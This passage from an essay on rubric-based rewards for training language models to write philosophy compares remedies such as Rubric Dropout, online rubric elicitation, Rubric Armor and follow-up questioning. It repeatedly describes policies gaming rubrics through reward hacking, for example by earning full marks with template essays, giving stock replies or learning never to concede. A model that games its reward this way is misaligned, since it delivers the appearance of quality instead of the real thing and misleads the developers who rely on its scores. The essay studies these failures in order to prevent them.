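The total rubric score rose just as fast as with a plain sum, so the method didn't help merely by slowing training. It had little advantage over Rubric Dropout in medicine, where the weights were already fairly even across dimensions.

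For philosophy, each argumentative virtue could be a separate dimension. A policy could then no longer make up for caricaturing its opponents by meeting six criteria about objections. But dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences, so if eight essays are almost equally charitable, a slight error by the judge could count as much as a real difference in how well they handle objections. Equal weights would also encourage unnecessary distinctions. Under the loose criteria, the two essays about promises tie on three virtues, so the template would win because it distinguishes private from public promises.

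Xia and colleagues also tried to reward qualities that a rubric omits. They took the score of a model trained on general human preferences, removed the part that the rubric scores could predict, and rewarded the remainder. This worked better in conversation than the rubric or the preference score alone. The remainder may include good judgment about philosophy, but also people's liking for confident prose. Neither method used any expert time.

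### Changing the rubric during training

Yang and colleagues developed Rubric Dropout because a criterion that never changes is easy to exploit. Once a policy learns to satisfy "well organised" with a tidy summary, it can earn the same points on every prompt. At each training step, they leave out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, keeping at least three, so a shortcut that exploits one criterion earns points only some of the time. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

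With Rubric Dropout leaving out half the criteria, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from a stronger judge late in training was 30.1 in medicine and 57.4 in science, compared with 28.2 and 50.4 without it. The model's peak score rose much less, from 31.2 to 31.5 in medicine and from 67.5 to 69.8 in science. Rubric Dropout therefore mainly slows the later decline. In science, quality still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A developer could get much of the benefit by stopping at the peak, but would need the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much, to know when to stop.

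Rubric Dropout needs no expert time and no extra calls to the judge. But a template that satisfies a whole rubric also satisfies any selection from it. Of the four loose criteria about promises, Rubric Dropout would leave out at most one, and on average this would be the one about distinctions a quarter of the time. The two essays would tie then, and the template would win the rest of the time.

Repeated criteria weaken the method further. If three criteria all require an objection, dropping each with probability one half removes the requirement only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues found that dropping similar criteria together improved the results. A philosophy rubric could easily have this problem, since "considers other views", "anticipates objections" and "acknowledges limitations" may all reward the same paragraph.

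Another option is to add criteria as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about acids still gets full marks, because nobody thought to write a criterion against it. During training, the method compares the policy's current answers with those of an earlier version. A model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria, about eight for each prompt. One of these criteria penalised "over-specification and over-enumeration".

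On AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, the trained model's win rate against a reference model rose from 46.4% with the original rubrics to 55.0% with the added criteria. Corrected for answer length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

Rezaei and colleagues started from about 49,000 criteria that people had written for the training prompts. Even at one minute each, writing them would take more than 800 hours. The model is also instructed to base every new criterion on something in one of the two answers. This is meant to stop it from inventing requirements, but it would be a limitation in philosophy. If every essay the policy writes overlooks the strongest objection to its thesis, comparing those essays won't reveal the objection.

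### Attacking the rubric before training

The promise template was useful because it showed what the loose criteria failed to require. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) automates this kind of test. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. For example, if a rubric only asks for the capital of France, the model can write that Paris is the capital and that it is in Asia. If a judge confirms that the answer meets the criteria and has the fault, another model rewrites the rubric to catch it. Further checks ensure that the bad answer now loses points and that the other valid criteria remain. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

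When tested on pairs of answers of known relative quality, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The repairs added hardly any criteria. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

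This is probably the remedy best suited to virtue templates, since it searches for them directly. It needs many model calls but no expert time. Its weak point is the judge that confirms the faults. If the judge rates inconvenience as a serious objection to keeping promises, it won't flag the template, so the rubric won't change. A philosopher could review the attacks instead, which should take much less time than writing every criterion, but nobody seems to have tested that.

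A rubric that rejects templates may still fail to distinguish a competent essay from an excellent one. *Chasing the Tail*, by Zhang and colleagues, explains mathematically why this matters. Suppose that the original model's answers have true qualities and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. After training, the average true quality is

$$Q = \frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

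where $g(u)$ is the true quality of answers that score $u$, and $\beta$ is the size of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The exponential gives high-scoring answers far more influence. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an answer that scores 1 counts about 148 times as much as one that scores 0.5. A template does most damage when it gets full marks, as it did under the loose rubric. Zhang and colleagues calculate that correctly ranking only the best tenth of answers can bring a model close to the best possible result, even if the reward misjudges the rest.

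GPT-4.1 finds criteria that separate the best answers by repeatedly comparing the two highest-scoring of 16 answers from strong models. For example, two medical answers that had tied differed in whether they said the patient urgently needed a scan. The trained model improved on more than health questions. Its win rate against a stronger model also rose from 31.3% to 39.7% on general requests and from 37.2% to 49.6% in finance. Comparing only one pair of answers from a weaker model helped much less.

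The improved rubrics were still far from reliable. For pairs of good answers, they agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, counting ties as failures. Reward hacking started later but still occurred. The experiments did not use experts to write the rubrics, but a philosophical version would need some excellent essays to compare and someone who can explain why one is better. GPT-4.1 may well detect that an answer omits a scan but may not detect that an essay's reply to an objection assumes what it is supposed to prove.

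### Supporters, critics and follow-up questions

All these remedies rely on a model to judge the quality of a finished text. In principle, someone who holds the view that an essay restates could judge the essay's charity better than a model can. Kantians could read a model's account of a Kantian argument, mixed with accounts by other Kantians, and say which they would accept as their own. Hardly anyone who doubts that we can wrong the dead would accept "life is for the living" as a statement of their reasons.

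Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test for people. Using it to reward a model is also best treated as a proposal, although someone may have tried it. Supporters can't read all million answers from a large training run, but they could train a judge and check it from time to time. Three supporters who each spent five minutes on each of 500 restatements would work 125 hours in total. Supporters might also prefer a flattering improvement on their argument to a faithful account of it, so a second reader should compare the restatement with the original text.

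For objections, another proposal is for a developer to show the thesis and its supporting argument to an independent critic who hasn't seen the writer's objection. The reward would be the product for the writer's objection divided by the product for the critic's best one. If the critic also thought of the principle that a wrong must make a life worse, with a product of 0.5, the template's objection would earn 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and the diary essay's would earn 1. This would be fairer than the raw product to writers with a well-supported thesis, because it compares their objection with the best one available. But a critic built from the same model as the policy would probably overlook the same objections, so some critics should be people or different models.

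In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) used follow-up questions as a test, though not as a reward. They asked nine models what to do in 200 moral dilemmas and then questioned them about their arguments. A judge identified the type of each argument and adapted the standard questions for that type to the case. For instance, someone who argues that a lie will spare a friend pain could be asked how likely that is and what else the lie might lead to. Two judges then scored the answers by Govier's criteria for a good argument, which require premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

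The judges found a failure in 18% of cases and agreed 89.6% of the time on whether there was one. Much of that agreement could be chance, because two judges who each reported failures at random in 18% of cases would agree about 70% of the time. Most of the models did well, with GPT-5.4 failing in 1% of cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 55% and Llama 3.3 in 51%.

Questioning a model about its essay can reveal that itwrote from a template and has nothing to add. If it were asked why inconvenience is the most serious objection to keeping promises to the dead, it would have to give a reason or abandon the claim. But a capable model might write a lazy essay and then answer very well. Its answers would show that it can argue, but the essay would be no better. A policy trained this way could also learn a stock reply to each standard question. The method needs little expert time, since people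 only had to review the 352 cases in which the judges disagreed.

The larger problem is how the test treats concessions. Weak answers were about as long as strong ones but contained more words like "might" and "could", and the models usually lost marks for qualifying their claims under questioning, not for contradicting themselves. Henselmans and colleagues point out that their scoring doesn't distinguish justified qualifications from unjustified ones. Used as a reward, it could teach a model never to concede. A developer would have to reward a concession when the question exposes a real weakness and penalise it when it doesn't, which again requires a judge that can distinguish good objections from bad ones.
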